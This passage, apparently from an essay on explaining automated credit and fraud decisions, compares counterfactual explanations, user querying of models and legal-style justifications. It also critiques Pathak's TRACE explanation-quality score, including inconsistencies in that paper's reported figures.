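Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find other errors. If a bank refuses a mortgage because it has recorded someone's debts wrongly, a counterfactual will reveal the mistake only if it happens to mention debts. Letting the applicant check the record is simpler and more reliable. Huang and Grote also describe a health model that rates a vegan as likely to develop chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But this patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron. The counterfactual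 "if you were not vegan" helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't apply to him.

Huang and Grote want people to be able to ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The limit is meant to stop anyone from copying the model or extracting private data. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend letting people try different inputs. In effect, both proposals would let applicants test the model, so they would depend less on what the company chooses to tell them. Case workers would cost money, and neither paper tests whether applicants would win more complaints this way.

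Górski goes further and calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", since a company can comply with the law by giving customers numbers they can't use. Judges aren't expected to describe the brain activity behind their decisions. They justify them with the facts of the case, the relevant rules and an argument connecting the two, and Górski would have lenders do the same.

A justification of this kind would probably help a rejected applicant more than a list of Shapley values. It would reveal less about what the model has learned, because a bank can write a sound legal argument for a refusal that its network reached through a shortcut. The EU court's phrase "actually applied" gives some protection, since it requires the company to describe what it really did. An applicant arguably needs both a faithful account of the main factors and a reason why they justify the decision.

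### Scoring explanations for an audit

Some companies may try to show auditors that their explanations are good enough by scoring them. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) proposes such a score and applies it to a deep network that checked 50,000 transactions a day for fraud at an unnamed financial firm, with 98.46% accuracy. By Pathak's account, auditors asked why the network had blocked one transaction, and the firm couldn't give an explanation that met the required standard, although it had both SHAP and LIME. The firm had the same problem with 23% of the network's decisions, and with 62% of those on transactions above $10,000, the riskiest category.

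Pathak rates the explanation of each decision as

*Q* = 0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Coverage is how much of the prediction the top SHAP features account for, agreement is how similarly SHAP and LIME rank the features, and stability is whether similar decisions get similar explanations over time. The firm's overall score is the share of decisions for which *Q* falls below a chosen threshold.

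This is one person's account of a system that outsiders can't identify, and some of its claims are doubtful. Pathak says that the share of poorly explained decisions rose by 0.8 percentage points a week for a year, which would add about 42 points, but the share ended at 23%. The paper also treats the AI Act's transparency rules for high-risk systems as in force since August 2026, although the EU has postponed them. According to SmarterArticles, the Act's high-risk category for credit assessment excludes fraud detection, so those rules may never apply to a system like this.

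Tracking unexplained decisions could still help a firm prepare for questions from customers and regulators. But none of the three components measures whether the network used the right evidence. SHAP and LIME can disagree even about a sound model, and the explanations for a network that relied on the same shortcut every day could score very well if both methods ranked that shortcut first.
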